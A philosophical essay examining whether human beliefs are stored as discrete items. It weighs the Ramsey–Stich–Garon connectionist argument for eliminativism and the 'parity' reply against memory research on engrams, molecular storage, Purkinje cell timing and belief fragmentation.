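# Are human beliefs stored as separate items? Memory research and the case against belief from neural networks

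## The argument from distributed networks and the reply that brains are no different

A person who learned at school that kangaroos are marsupials goes on believing it for decades, even while she is asleep. Philosophers call this a *standing belief*, as opposed to an *occurrent state*, which is a thought or pattern of activity happening now. Since she is not thinking about kangaroos while she sleeps, something else about her must make it true that she believes this. That raises the question of what that something is and where in her it lies.

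One answer is that a person who knows a fact about kangaroos has a separate item for it in her head, much as a library keeps a card in a drawer. Bendaña and Mandelbaum, in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, call this the "belief box" and contrast it with the "web of belief", in which all of a person's beliefs connect in one network that guides action as a whole. On either picture, we can still pick out a single belief. But perhaps we can't, because her brain holds what she knows about kangaroos in the same connections that hold what she knows about whales, train times and her own address, with no part reserved for any one fact.

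Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that if human memory works like a certain kind of artificial neural network, then there are no beliefs. Eliminativism is the view that beliefs and desires, as everyday thought conceives them, do not exist. A common reply, the parity argument, is that brains also seem to store memories in spread-out, overlapping form, so any conclusion the argument establishes about networks also applies to people. Language models have given the dispute practical relevance. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) still see "significant uncertainty" about whether belief is a useful notion for such systems, although they find that it fits highly capable ones.

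### What commonsense psychology takes a belief to be

Commonsense psychology, or "folk psychology", is the everyday practice of explaining people's behavior by what they believe and want. Ramsey and colleagues treat it as a theory that posits beliefs, much as an old theory of burning posited phlogiston. Chemists gave up that theory and concluded that phlogiston does not exist. Astronomers gave up Ptolemy's theory of the heavens but still believed in planets. On their account, a posit survives a change of theory if the new theory contains something similar enough to count as the same thing under a better description. Ramsey and colleagues know of no general rule for deciding this and admit that it is a judgment call.

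*What is folk psychology?* (Stich and Ravenscroft 1994) separates the steps in the argument for eliminativism. An eliminativist typically holds that "belief" is a term in a commonsense theory, that the theory is seriously mistaken, that a mature science of the mind will not mention beliefs, and that beliefs do not exist. One could accept the first three claims without accepting the last. The 1990 argument is meant to establish the last claim by describing a possible science of memory in which nothing even resembles a belief.

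According to Ramsey and colleagues, commonsense psychology takes beliefs to be functionally discrete, to have meaning, and to cause other beliefs and behaviour. Anything that resembles a belief would need these features, and they call the combination *propositional modularity*. Discreteness is the contentious feature, and they explain it mostly by example.

Henry wakes from a nap and has completely forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, but he has forgotten nothing else. Nothing about this story seems odd, which shows that people talk as if a belief can come or go on its own. Ramsey and colleagues accept that nobody could have this belief without many background beliefs about cars, keys and refrigerators, but given that background, the one belief can vanish while the rest stay.

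In their other main example, a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train is out of service. Either belief would be enough to show that the butler is lying, and Clouseau concludes that he is. Commonsense psychology assumes that there is a fact about which belief he used. He may have known about the hotel for months but, on this occasion, reached his conclusion only from his belief about the train. The same goes for desires. Alice wants to send some e-mail and wants to talk to her research assistant. Either desire would be enough to make her go to the office, but perhaps she went because of only one of them.

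Psychologists had models of memory that fit this picture well. In a semantic network of the type Allan Collins and Ross Quillian developed, each proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts it involves. Remembering happens when activation spreads along the links. A modeller can delete the node for "cats have paws" without changing anything else, and a given search may reach its answer without activating that node. Such a network can therefore represent the cases of Henry and Clouseau as common sense describes them.

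### Networks A and B

A connectionist network consists of simple units, each with a numerical level of activation, and of connections between them. Every connection has a weight, a number that fixes how strongly one unit pushes another up or down. Units beyond the input layer also have a bias, a constant that enters the sum. Ramsey and colleagues built a small example, Network A, with 16 input units, 4 hidden units and 1 output unit. In a standard network of this shape each hidden unit computes

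h = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₆x₁₆ + b)

where the x's are the inputs (each 0 or 1), the w's are the weights, b is the bias, and f squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. The output unit does the same with the four values of h. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, that makes 64 weights into the hidden layer, 4 into the output unit, and 5 biases. Those 73 numbers are the network's entire long-term memory.

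The network had to classify sixteen propositions, ten of them true ("dogs have fur", "fish have gills") and six false ("cats have gills", "fish have fleas"). Each input was a string of sixteen ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for the feature. Training used back propagation, which compares the output with the right answer and then adjusts all the weights and biases slightly to reduce the error. Training stopped once the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The trained network also gave the right output for propositions outside its training set, such as a high value for "cats have legs" and a low value for "cats have scales".

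Network A has no single node that stores the information that dogs have fur and could be deleted to remove it. The code for that proposition switches on eight input units, six of which are also on for "cats have fur". Every weight leading out of those six units enters both calculations, so adjusting one to improve the answer about dogs also changes the sum for cats. Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, explains the usual term for this: the information needed for one pattern is "superposed" on the information needed for others. Ramsey and colleagues argue that, unlike in Clouseau's case, it makes no sense to ask whether a particular piece of information, such as that about fish gills, helped to produce the output about dogs.

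Network B was trained the same way, with one more truth in the set, "fish have eggs". In a semantic network, the extra fact would be an extra node. The differences between Network B and the first network, however, are "many and widespread", and no particular group of them is the belief that fish have eggs.

The comparison proves a little less than it seems to, because Network B was trained separately on seventeen propositions rather than produced by teaching Network A one more. Training runs that start from different random weights generally end with different weights even when the training set is identical, so the many differences between the two networks do not measure the effect of one added proposition. To measure that, someone would have to take a single trained network, try to add or remove one proposition, and see how much else changes.

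Ramsey and colleagues also use the two networks to make a point about scientific kinds, which they credit to Jerry Fodor, a prominent critic of connectionism. Both networks carry the information that dogs have fur, as would indefinitely many others trained on a few more or fewer propositions. Described in terms of units and weights, these networks have nothing in common that a psychologist could generalise about; they form a "chaotically disjunctive set". Commonsense psychology, by contrast, treats everyone who believes that dogs have fur as a real kind governed by rough laws.

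Plenty of connectionist models escape all this. In some of them one unit stands for dogs and another for fur, and a strong connection between the two could pass for the belief that dogs have fur. The argument covers only models that meet three conditions:

- they spread their information widely over weights and biases;
- their individual hidden units do not stand for anything one could name (Paul Smolensky's word is "subsymbolic");
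- their makers intend them as models of cognition, and not merely of the machinery on which cognition runs.

### Could the belief be a pattern, or a disposition?

Several critics thought that Ramsey and colleagues had looked for the belief in the wrong place. When Network A receives "dogs have fur", its four hidden units take on the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. These values can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a four-dimensional space, with a different point for each proposition. The critics suggested that this pattern of activation could be the belief.

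The 1990 paper answers this with the belief that kangaroos are marsupials. A reader had held that belief for years but had probably not used it that day until the paper mentioned it. A pattern of activation exists only while the network is processing the relevant input, and the network has at most one such pattern at a time, whereas people have an enormous number of beliefs at once. This reply seems right, and the distinction it relies on, between occurrent beliefs (those in use) and standing beliefs (those held whether or not they are in use), has lasted. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, puts occurrent attitudes in a network's activations and standing ones in its weights. His example of a standing attitude is the belief that Paris is the capital of France, which people hold even when they are asleep.

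Ned Block and Frank Jackson suggested, more plausibly, that the standing belief may be the network's *disposition* to produce the pattern when it receives the proposition as input. A sugar cube is soluble even when it is dry, and a network could likewise have thousands of dispositions at once while inactive. Ramsey and colleagues accept that dispositions last, but object that they are the wrong sort of lasting state. The disposition to respond one way to the proposition about the train rests on the same weights as the disposition to respond another way to the proposition about the hotel, so nobody can say that one played a part in Clouseau's inference and the other did not.

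This reply may also count against the rival, symbol-based models of the mind. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, points out that those models do not have a separate symbol for everything a person believes either. Most people believe that no kangaroo has ever been Pope, for example, but few have a stored sentence that says so. Defenders of symbol-based models therefore treat many standing beliefs as dispositions too, and according to Egan they had not explained how such a belief comes to play a part in a train of thought. If dispositions cannot be beliefs, a large share of what people believe would not count as belief on the symbol-based models either.

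### The parity argument

Ramsey and colleagues argued only that if connectionist models of this sort turn out to be the best accounts of human belief and memory, then beliefs, like phlogiston, do not exist. They did not try to show that the models are correct, and thought it too early to tell. When critics objected that tiny networks are a poor model of human memory, Ramsey and colleagues replied that their conditional would be true by default if its antecedent were false.

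So the antecedent was about human beings. Someone who objects "but human brains are like that too" appears to have supplied the premise the eliminativist was missing, not a counterexample. Writing out the parity argument helps show what more is needed to turn the observation into a refutation.

1. If the correct account of a system's memory is distributed and superposed, with no functionally discrete state for each proposition, then the system has no beliefs as commonsense psychology conceives them.
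2. The memory of certain artificial networks is like that.
3. Human memory is like that.
4. So if those networks lack beliefs for this reason, people lack them for the same reason.
5. People do have beliefs.
6. So premise 1 is false, and distributed storage does not rule out belief.

Line 4 is the parity claim. It works against anyone who applies the 1990 argument to machines while exempting people, but not against an eliminativist, who will agree with it. It counts against the 1990 argument itself only when combined with premise 5, that people do have beliefs. Chalmers comes close to the full argument when he remarks that connectionist systems can have propositional attitudes, and that "even if humans are such systems" beliefs and desires will remain central to how people explain one another.

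Ramsey and colleagues foresaw that readers who were certain that people have beliefs might infer that human memory is not a distributed network. They expected Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who had attacked connectionism two years earlier, to welcome this inference. Defenders of parity cannot make it, because they assert in premise 3 that human memory is a distributed network. To maintain that people have beliefs, they have to deny that distributed storage rules out belief.

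There are three ways to respond to the argument. Eliminativists accept the result for people as well as networks and give up premise 5.

Others reject premise 1 by denying that belief needs discrete storage. According to Stich, Andy Clark and Daniel Dennett hold that commonsense psychology makes no demands on a believer's "innards". Egan also denies that belief needs discrete storage, but still allows that beliefs are inner causes. Stich comments that philosophers had been deciding what ordinary people think a belief is without studying them, and that someone ought to do that research.

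The remaining option is to deny premise 3 and hold that brains store memories separately in a way that Network A does not. The argument would then apply to networks but not to people. Neuroscience bears most directly on this response, though what counts as storing memories separately needs to be defined with some care.

### Three questions inside the word "discrete"

A critic suggested to Ramsey and colleagues that a trained network might store its propositions discretely but covertly, as a computer running a word processor can store sentences. The computer may scatter the parts of a sentence across distant memory addresses, so that somebody looking through the memory would struggle to locate the sentence. Still, a person who knew enough about the system could erase that sentence by altering the right addresses and leave every other sentence intact.

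They conceded that it might. They had no proof that such a hidden code was impossible, and they agreed that finding one would seriously undermine their argument. Until somebody gave a reason to expect one, they thought, the bare possibility was no great threat. That may have been fair in 1990. But the concession matters for everything that follows, because it separates questions that the word "discrete" tends to run together:

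- Does the item have a place of its own?
- Can the system gain or lose the item alone?
- Can the item be active alone, while others stay idle?

The scattered sentence has no single location, yet the user can delete it without deleting anything else. So by the 1990 paper's own standard, commonsense psychology does not require each belief to have its own location. In the paper's examples, Henry loses his belief about the keys while keeping his other beliefs, and Clouseau's belief about the train acts without the others.

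Either of these last two can also hold without the other. Suppose the word processor counts the words in a file. The user can delete any sentence separately, but every sentence contributes to every count, so none produces the count while the others do nothing. A piano shows the reverse. A C major chord can sound while F major is silent, but the two chords share the note C, so a technician who removes the C strings spoils both. An experimenter who has shown that a memory can be switched on by itself has therefore not yet shown that it can be removed by itself.

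Perhaps no belief is ever lost strictly "alone". Egan observes that if Henry forgets he has unplugged the phone, he no longer believes that he has unplugged *something*, or that nobody can reach him by phone. Henry's case requires that he can lose one belief, along with whatever depends on it, and keep unrelated beliefs. Brains could meet that standard even if their memories overlapped a good deal.

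### Why findings about cells do not settle it

Premise 3 can fail because of the condition that the network be a cognitive model. Many psychologists compare a theory of the mind with a program, and one program can run on very different machines. A modeller may therefore offer a network as a description of the hardware on which some other psychological process runs, and that process could be a semantic network with a node for every belief. A network that only implements separate beliefs is compatible with them, just as a computer can store separate sentences at scattered memory addresses. A modeller may instead offer the network as a psychological theory in its own right, in which case it competes with the semantic network and at most one of them is correct. The 1990 argument is about networks of this second kind.

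Now suppose that an experimenter records from a thousand neurons and finds that each of them takes part in hundreds of memories. She has learned something about the hardware. Whether the best psychological theory of the person running on that hardware contains separate beliefs is still open. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism*, Pylyshyn made this point against an earlier argument from neuroscience: the wiring of the brain is the wrong level at which to look for beliefs, just as a computer's circuitry is the wrong level at which to look for the symbols in its programs. Egan adds that presumably *neither* camp's posits match up with functionally discrete pieces of neural hardware. She compares the gene for sickle cell anaemia, which has a distinct effect on the body even if its chemical structure has no distinct role in biochemistry. (This was an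 unlucky choice, since biochemists had traced the disease to a single altered amino acid in the 1950s, but the general point survives.)

Cells are still relevant. Whether a belief can be lost or used alone depends on what a system does when something in it changes, and an intervention on cells can test that. If an experimenter could remove one memory from an animal and leave its closest neighbours working, she would have done to a brain what the knowledgeable tamperer does to the word processor, and the memory would be functionally discrete in the sense that Ramsey and colleagues allowed. A failure would be harder to interpret, because it might mean that the memories are inseparable or only that the tools are crude.

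Rival and mere implementation may not be the only options either. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) presents evidence of implicit symbolic structure across a wide range of networks, and argues from it against both traditional readings. The "eliminative" reading, which here concerns symbols and not beliefs, holds that cognitive theories can drop symbols altogether. The "implementational" reading holds that successful networks simply implement symbol systems. The paper proposes that they do so only approximately. If brains are similar, functional discreteness could be a matter of degree, and premises 1 and 3 would both need restating with some indication of how much discreteness is enough.

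### The parts of the brain that matter here

Testing premise 3 requires some biology. A *neuron* is a nerve cell that sends brief electrical pulses to other cells. A *synapse* is a junction where one neuron affects another. Synapses become stronger or weaker with experience, which is why modellers compare them to the weights in a network. Many synapses sit on *dendritic spines*, tiny knobs on the branches through which a neuron receives signals. Spines can appear, change size and disappear.

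The *hippocampus* is a curled structure deep in each temporal lobe, and people with severe damage to it struggle to form new memories of events. The *amygdala* lies just in front of the hippocampus and is important for learning what to fear. The *cortex* is the brain's folded outer sheet, and much of a person's long-settled knowledge seems to depend on it.

Richard Semon, a German zoologist, coined the word *engram* early in the twentieth century for the physical trace left by an experience. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Semon left open whether engrams sit in particular cells or regions or spread more widely. Karl Lashley's experiments with damage to the cortex later supported the idea that they spread widely, and in 1949 Donald Hebb proposed that memories reside in populations of connected neurons. Researchers can now capture and artificially reactivate such populations.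 These neurons lie in particular regions, such as the hippocampus or the amygdala, but also belong to wider brain networks, so memory storage can be both local and distributed.

Psychologists also distinguish kinds of memory by what the memory is about. *Episodic memory* is memory of events in one's own past, such as a tenth birthday party. *Semantic memory* is memory of general facts and the meanings of words. The belief about kangaroos is semantic, and most people who have it could not name the day they acquired it. Henry's belief that his keys are in the refrigerator is harder to classify. It concerns a fact, but he learned that fact on a single occasion and might recover it by remembering putting the keys there.

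## The view that brains store memories as separate items

The parity argument depends on the premise that human memory is superposed, with no functionally discrete state for each thing a person remembers or believes. Some philosophers and scientists deny this. Their evidence includes how people forget events such as birthday parties and how ants find their nests, and they don't all mean the same thing by "separate".

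### Files with an index

Andonovski, in *Engrams as Mental Files* (2024), starts from an idea philosophers developed to explain how a thought can be about one particular person. When someone meets a woman, they open a mental file on her. The file remains about her even if much of what it contains is wrong, because it refers to the person they met and not to whoever best fits the description. Andonovski proposes that engrams do the same for events. Someone who attends a party opens a file on it, and they use that file when they recall the party years later, even if some of the details have changed.

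He defines a set of representations as discrete if the system that uses them can tell each one from the others and there are gaps between them, as there are between the letters of the alphabet. Memories can meet this definition even if each one is spread over thousands of cells and shares many of them with other memories.

Critics had argued that such sharing makes separate engrams impossible, because each new experience changes the same synapses and the effect of any one experience should eventually disappear. Andonovski replies that overlap comes in degrees. Two memories that use exactly the same resources have in effect merged, but two that share only some can still work as distinct states.

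He suggests that an index in the hippocampus keeps them distinct. Teyler and DiScenna proposed in the 1980s that an experience activates many areas of cortex at once, and that a small population of hippocampal neurons becomes linked to the whole pattern. When a cue later reactivates those neurons, they reinstate the pattern in the cortex. On the usual reading, the hippocampal neurons contain no description of the party, just as an entry in a book's index gives page numbers rather than the content of the pages. Memories of two parties could share the cortical cells for cake and candles and still have different index entries.

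Some of the support comes from experiments on rodents. Experimenters can make an animal behave as if it remembers an experience by using light to switch on cells that were active during it, amounting to a few per cent of the cells in parts of the hippocampus. Inhibiting the hippocampus also stops the pattern of activity in the cortex from returning.

Other evidence comes from human behavior. People largely agree on where one event ends and the next begins, and they remember information within an event better than information that crosses a boundary. Horner and colleagues (2015) and Joensen and colleagues (2020) found that people tend to recall or forget the details of an event together, so someone who can recall where an event happened can usually also recall who was there. Michelmann and colleagues (2023) asked people who had watched a film to move in memory from one moment to a later one.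 The number of events in between predicted how long this took better than the length of the film segment did.

These findings fit the idea of a file, but they mainly concern how closely the parts of one memory are linked. Henry's case, in which he forgot only where his keys were, requires a memory that can disappear without taking others with it. The details of each event could be closely linked even if the events themselves were hard to separate. The index would make the events separable. Destroying the index for one party should make the memory of that party unrecoverable, while the cortical cells for cake and candles remain available for other memories.

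The argument also has to rest on the index because the definition of discreteness is so weak. Network A produces a different pattern in its hidden units for each proposition, so it too can tell its inputs apart, but it has nothing that remains separate for each proposition while the network is idle. If the indexing theory is right, brains do have such a thing for events. That would directly support the claim that one memory can be active alone and, less directly, the claim that one can be lost alone, although the file as a whole would still have no place of its own.

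Felipe De Brigard accepts a version of the index but describes the engram as a disposition of the brain's network to return to an earlier state. Andonovski objects that such a disposition cannot explain recall, because it is defined by the recall it produces. The explanation would have to come from whatever physical structure underlies the disposition. Block and Jackson had a similar dispute with Ramsey and colleagues over whether a standing belief could be a disposition.

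Evidence that people ordinarily forget the details of an event independently of one another could count against the file theory. So could evidence that disabling one index regularly damages unrelated memories. A change in the cells would not be enough, because Andonovski expects the cortical pattern to vary between recalls and accepts that the index must then vary too. On his view, a file remains the same file as long as the causal chain is unbroken. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test.

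He also limits the theory to episodic memory and takes no position on whether remembering African capitals requires engrams. He doubts how much rodent fear experiments reveal about episodic memory. So the theory might cover Henry's memory of putting the keys in the refrigerator, but it leaves open how anyone stores the belief that kangaroos are marsupials.

### Numbers that an ant has to keep

*The physical basis of memory* (Gallistel, 2021) makes the much stronger claim that brains must store facts. Most neuroscientists think that learning changes the strength of synapses and that memories therefore consist of associations. Gallistel objects that an association is not a fact. Nothing can be inferred from a bare link between two people, who might be former spouses or might own a carwash together. To guide behavior, a brain needs to store which of these is true.

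His main example is the desert ant. It wanders over a salt pan looking for food and then heads straight home, so it must keep a running total of how far it has gone and in what direction. When it finds food, it stores a copy of the current total as the food's location, then reverses the total to get the direction of the nest. It can use the stored location again on a later trip.

So the ant's brain must be able to store a quantity indefinitely and retrieve it for use in a new calculation. Human memory must do this too. For example, a parent asked to collect the dry cleaning on the way to the preschool combines distances, traffic and waiting times that she learned on different occasions, when nobody could have known she would need them together.

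Computers store items separately in addressable registers. Each register holds a string of bits, and a program finds it by its address. In an essay in Nautilus, Gallistel compares registers to genes, which store inherited information in DNA. He recalls asking roomfuls of colleagues how a changed pattern of synapses could store a number, and says they were stumped or would not answer.

Gallistel thinks that the registers are probably molecules inside neurons, and RNA is his leading candidate. His reasons are speed and cost. An ant that covers a kilometer in paces of one millimeter takes a million paces, and its position has two coordinates, so its brain needs about two million distinguishable symbols in under an hour. Growing new synapses for them would take far too long. Each position in a strand of RNA can hold one of four chemical letters, which is two bits of information. Eleven letters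 are therefore enough for a 21-bit number, and

2²¹ = 2,097,152

Adding a letter uses one molecule of ATP, which supplies the cell's energy. Storing both coordinates would use fewer than 100 ATP molecules, whereas Gallistel estimates that transmitting a single nerve impulse uses about 100 million.

The argument from energy use is better than the argument from speed. Gallistel estimates that a cell needs about a fifth of a second to build a 21-bit strand, and in that time his ant takes nearly sixty paces. It could not write a new strand at every pace unless many molecular machines worked in parallel. The ant may instead keep the running total in some faster form and write a strand only when it finds food, but then the two million symbols are no longer a reason to think that the total is stored in molecules. This objection doesn't affect the energy comparison, because building even a million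 new pairs of strands would take less energy than one nerve impulse.

If Gallistel is right, memories are discrete in all three senses. Each register has its own location, and a cell could read or change one without affecting the others. His view also weakens much of the evidence for parity. He compares the firing of neurons to the lights in a phone's screen, which display what the phone has read from memory but store none of it. If that comparison holds, recordings of the same neurons firing in many different memories would not show whether those memories overlap in storage.

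O'Sullivan (2025) argues in *Engrams reconsidered* that comparing brains with computers is a mistake. On this view, living systems do not keep memory separate from the machinery that works on it, so searching for registers and bits is likely to mislead. A water tank, for example, keeps a running total of what flows into it without recording any numbers. But the tank does not explain how the ant remembers the food's location while its own running total keeps changing. Some part of the brain has to hold the old value, whether or not that part resembles a register.

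### A cell that learns a delay

The best evidence for storage inside cells comes from a simple kind of learning. If an experimenter repeatedly sounds a tone and then blows a puff of air at an animal's eye, the animal learns to blink just before the puff. *Purkinje cells*, large neurons in the cerebellum at the back of the brain, control the blink. They normally fire steadily, which inhibits the cells they act on, and the eyelid closes when they pause.

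On the standard account, the timing comes from outside the Purkinje cell. Different *granule cells*, which send it signals along parallel fibers, become active at different moments after the tone. Learning weakens the synapses from the granule cells active shortly before the puff, so the Purkinje cell pauses at the right moment.

Johansson, Jirenhed, Rasmussen and colleagues (2014), in *Memory trace and timing mechanism localized to cerebellar Purkinje cells*, removed that source of timing. Working with ferrets, they stimulated the parallel fibers directly, sending a pulse to the same fibers every 10 milliseconds for 200 to 800 milliseconds. They then stimulated the *climbing fiber*, the input that normally signals the puff. As Gershman (2022) explains in *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity*, nothing in the parallel fiber input distinguished one moment from another, so weakening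 all of the fibers' synapses equally could not have produced a well-timed pause.

The cells learned to pause at the right time anyway. The review *Encoding Temporal Features of Skilled Movements* reports that, across different intervals, the pause was deepest about 75 milliseconds before the second stimulus was due, and that the timing persisted when the experimenters blocked inhibition from neighboring cells. Gershman adds that a single cell can learn more than one interval. In *The Coding Question* (2017), Gallistel concludes that the learned duration is stored somewhere in a chain of chemical signals inside the cell.

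A recent attempt to study this learning outside the animal had mixed results. In *Classical conditioning of Purkinje cell responses in vitro*, Gornov, Moulin and Johansson (2026) gave similar training to cells in slices of mouse cerebellum. In the main comparison, ten cells that received both kinds of stimulation came to fire less during the first, while six that received only the first showed no reliable change. So cells in a slice can learn to reduce their firing, but the reduction was not timed to the interval, and timing is the part that matters for Gallistel. Gornov and colleagues suggest that the recordings may have been too short for the timing to develop.

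A memory stored inside the cell could still be stored at its synapses. In *A biochemical mechanism for time-encoding memory formation within individual synapses*, Mandwal, Orlandi and colleagues (2021) built a model in which chemical processes within a Purkinje cell's individual synapses store the interval. Even if a cell can keep time by itself, other cells may contribute to the timing in an intact brain. In *A cerebellar granule cell–climbing fiber computation*, Garcia-Garcia, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found that as mice learned to expect water after a delay, many granule cells developed activity that rose at different rates until the water came. However, those delays lasted seconds, much longer than the ones in the ferret experiment.

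Specialists have not settled whether Purkinje cells store an animal's memory of a time interval. *Quantitative properties of the creation and activation of a cell-intrinsic duration-encoding engram* (2022) treats the Purkinje cell as the place where the animal remembers the interval. *Purkinje cells in eyeblink conditioning*, a systematic review of animal studies, finds no support for a single mechanism and leaves open whether these cells store the memory.

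At most, the ferret experiment supports the claim that one learned quantity can be stored in its own place. Gallistel's argument requires a quantity that many different calculations can use, but the interval in this experiment controls only the timing of a pause. Nobody has shown that another part of the brain can read the interval and, for example, add it to a second one. Showing this would greatly strengthen his case. His case would be weaker if better slice experiments found no timed pauses without patterned input, or if someone showed how ordinary synapses store a number that other circuits can use.

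### Facts in the nucleus, skills at the synapse

Gershman agrees with Gallistel that synapses are very unlikely to store facts over the long term. But he thinks Gallistel's account gives synaptic change no function. Synaptic change may use around a tenth of the cortex's energy and appears to be causally related to learned behavior.

Gershman's solution is to divide memory in two. A doctor, for example, knows that measles causes spots, and with practice she also learns to recognize measles quickly from the spots. Gershman calls the knowledge of how causes produce observations a *generative model* and the fast route back from observations to causes an *inference model*. He proposes that molecules inside the cell store the generative model and synapses store the inference model.

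The two parts work together to solve one mathematical problem. Let x be what the senses deliver, z the hidden causes, and θ the parameters of the generative model. Working out z and θ exactly from x is usually too hard, so the brain uses an approximate distribution, q. For any choice of q,

log p(x) = D − F

where D measures how far q is from the exact answer and is never negative. F is the *free energy*, the average under q of log [q(z, θ | x) / p(x, z, θ)]. Evaluating F does not require knowing the exact answer. Since the left-hand side does not depend on q, any change to q that lowers F must lower D by the same amount. Gershman then splits the approximation into two factors:

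q(z, θ | x) = q_φ(z | x) · q_λ(θ | x)

Synapses hold φ, which governs quick guesses about causes. Chemical marks on DNA, or on the proteins that package it, might hold λ, which governs the cell's estimate of the generative model. Learning adjusts both to reduce F.

This would explain why some treatments that disrupt synapses seem to hide a memory without destroying it, and why memories appear to pass between animals in some experiments. RNA from trained sea slugs made untrained slugs more sensitive to touch, and worms that ate the remains of trained worms avoided a harmful bacterium that they would normally have approached. But early studies of memory transfer had inconsistent results, and by one count only about half of those in rodents found any transfer. Becoming more sensitive to touch is also very different from learning a fact.

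Gershman describes much of the theory as speculative, and nobody knows what code the molecules would use. The theory is also hard to use against parity, because molecular storage need not be separate storage. The molecules in Gershman's theory hold the parameters of a model, and one parameter could affect many facts, just as one weight does in Network A. Facts would then be superposed in the nucleus instead of the synapses. Gallistel's registers would rule this out, but Gershman's theory does not require registers, so it does not clearly support discreteness in any of the three senses. For the theory to support discreteness, biologists would have to find a molecular change that altered one stored fact and left similar facts alone. A change that altered many facts at once would count against reading the theory as an account of separate items.

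### Beliefs in fragments

Psychological evidence may bear on the 1990 argument more directly than any of this, because that argument is about networks as theories of cognition. In *Against Dispositionalism* (2018), Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum respond to Eric Schwitzgebel, who holds that to believe something is to be disposed to act, think and feel in certain ways. They argue that a belief is a relation to a structured mental representation, and that psychologists can discover what the relation is by studying how people acquire, store and change beliefs.

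Mandelbaum has supported this approach with an experiment by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues (1990). People read unfamiliar definitions, such as that a "monishna" is a star, and then learned whether each was true or false. When a distraction interrupted them, they later tended to remember false definitions as true, but not true ones as false. Perhaps people first accept a statement and mark it as false only with further effort. That would be easy to understand if each statement were an item that could be marked. Later experiments found that the effect could disappear when people gained information from learning that a statement was false, so this may not be how people usually form beliefs.

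Bendaña and Mandelbaum add that people keep their beliefs in many separate stores, or fragments. The philosopher David Lewis gave an example from his own life. He once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. In a single web of belief, the conflict should have been hard to miss. If the beliefs were in different fragments that he used in different situations, he could easily have gone years without noticing it. The same idea would help explain the case of Inspector Clouseau, whose belief about the hotel might have been in a fragment that he did not use when he decided that the butler was lying.

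Fragmentation supports the claim that some beliefs can be active while others stay idle, but it gives less support to the claim that each belief is separate from every other. Lewis's mistake requires a barrier between groups of beliefs, but the beliefs within a group could all share the same connections. For example, a mind made of many small copies of Network A would be fragmented.

*The Best Game in Town* (2023), by Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Mandelbaum, argues that much of thinking uses a language-like code whose parts can be separated and recombined. In tests of visual memory, for example, people can forget an object's color and still remember its orientation. Quick, automatic judgments also seem to respond to the content of a sentence. In an experiment by Thomas Mann and Melissa Ferguson (2015), people formed a bad impression of a man after reading that he had broken into his neighbors'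 houses. When they then learned that the houses had been on fire and that he had gone in to rescue children, even their automatic reactions to him became favorable. Such a quick reversal is hard to explain if these reactions come only from slowly built associations.

Nuhu Osman Attah and Edouard Machery note that Quilty-Dunn and colleagues allow for mental formats besides the language-like one, and argue that the evidence fits those formats too. A more serious gap for the parity argument is that much of this evidence is about occurrent states, such as what a person is seeing or judging now, rather than about how thoughts are stored. A system could store thousands of facts in the same connections and still build well-structured thoughts from them when needed.

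A better test would be to check how learning something new affects people's standing beliefs. Training Network A on a new fact about dogs changes weights that it also uses for cats. If learning a fact regularly disturbed people's beliefs about similar things, even when the new fact gave them no reason to revise those beliefs, that would count heavily against the view that people store their beliefs as separate items.

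## The view that brains and networks both store by overlap

Many philosophers accept that brains, like Network A, store many pieces of information in the same connections. They disagree about what this implies for belief. Some conclude that nobody has beliefs. Others think that a belief can share its connections with many other beliefs and still have its own effects. Still others think that everyday talk about belief isn't about how beliefs are stored.

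### If nobody has beliefs

Paul Churchland argued against belief before anyone had trained Network A. In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981), he treats commonsense psychology as an empirical theory and judges it by its record. He argues that it explains little about why people sleep, what goes wrong in mental illness or how infants learn before they can speak, and that it has hardly changed since ancient Greece. It also fits badly with biology and neuroscience, which fit well with each other. Churchland therefore expects a completed neuroscience to replace it and to do without beliefs and desires.

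He expects neuroscience to keep some notion of representation. In his later work, he holds that the brain's knowledge of the world, including physical skills as well as facts, lies in changeable, superposed connections. On this view, a full account of how Clouseau's brain got from the butler's story to an accusation would mention neither a belief about the hotel nor a belief about the train, so the question of which belief Clouseau used would have no answer.

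Most of Churchland's 1981 case has little to do with storage, and parts of it are weak. For example, he counts it against commonsense psychology that it doesn't explain sleep, but a theory of why people act as they do doesn't have to. Van der Burg and Eardley (2000), in *Does the Man on the Clapham Omnibus have a Labcoat*, accept that the argument is valid but deny that commonsense psychology is an empirical theory. They also object that the argument relies on an unstated promise about what neuroscience will achieve. The 1990 argument is more specific because it concerns a feature that beliefs are supposed to have and a kind of memory that seems to lack it.

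Stich came to doubt that even this could show that beliefs don't exist. In *From connectionism to eliminativism*, he had expected radical conclusions to follow if Smolensky's kind of network could model a broad range of psychology. But a year after the 1990 paper, he argued in *Do True Believers Exist?* that even if commonsense psychology says many false things about beliefs, it doesn't follow that there are no beliefs. To draw that conclusion, an eliminativist also needs an account of when a word from a mistaken theory still refers to something.

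On a simple description theory, "belief" refers to whatever fits nearly all of commonsense psychology's claims about beliefs. This makes eliminativism too easy to establish, because every current theory probably contains some mistakes. If a few mistakes meant that the things a theory describes didn't exist, almost nothing that scientists now believe in would exist. William Lycan prefers a causal-historical theory, on which "belief" refers to some real kind of inner state even if people are very wrong about it. But eliminativism is then too hard to establish, because phlogiston might exist too, as oxygen under a bad description.

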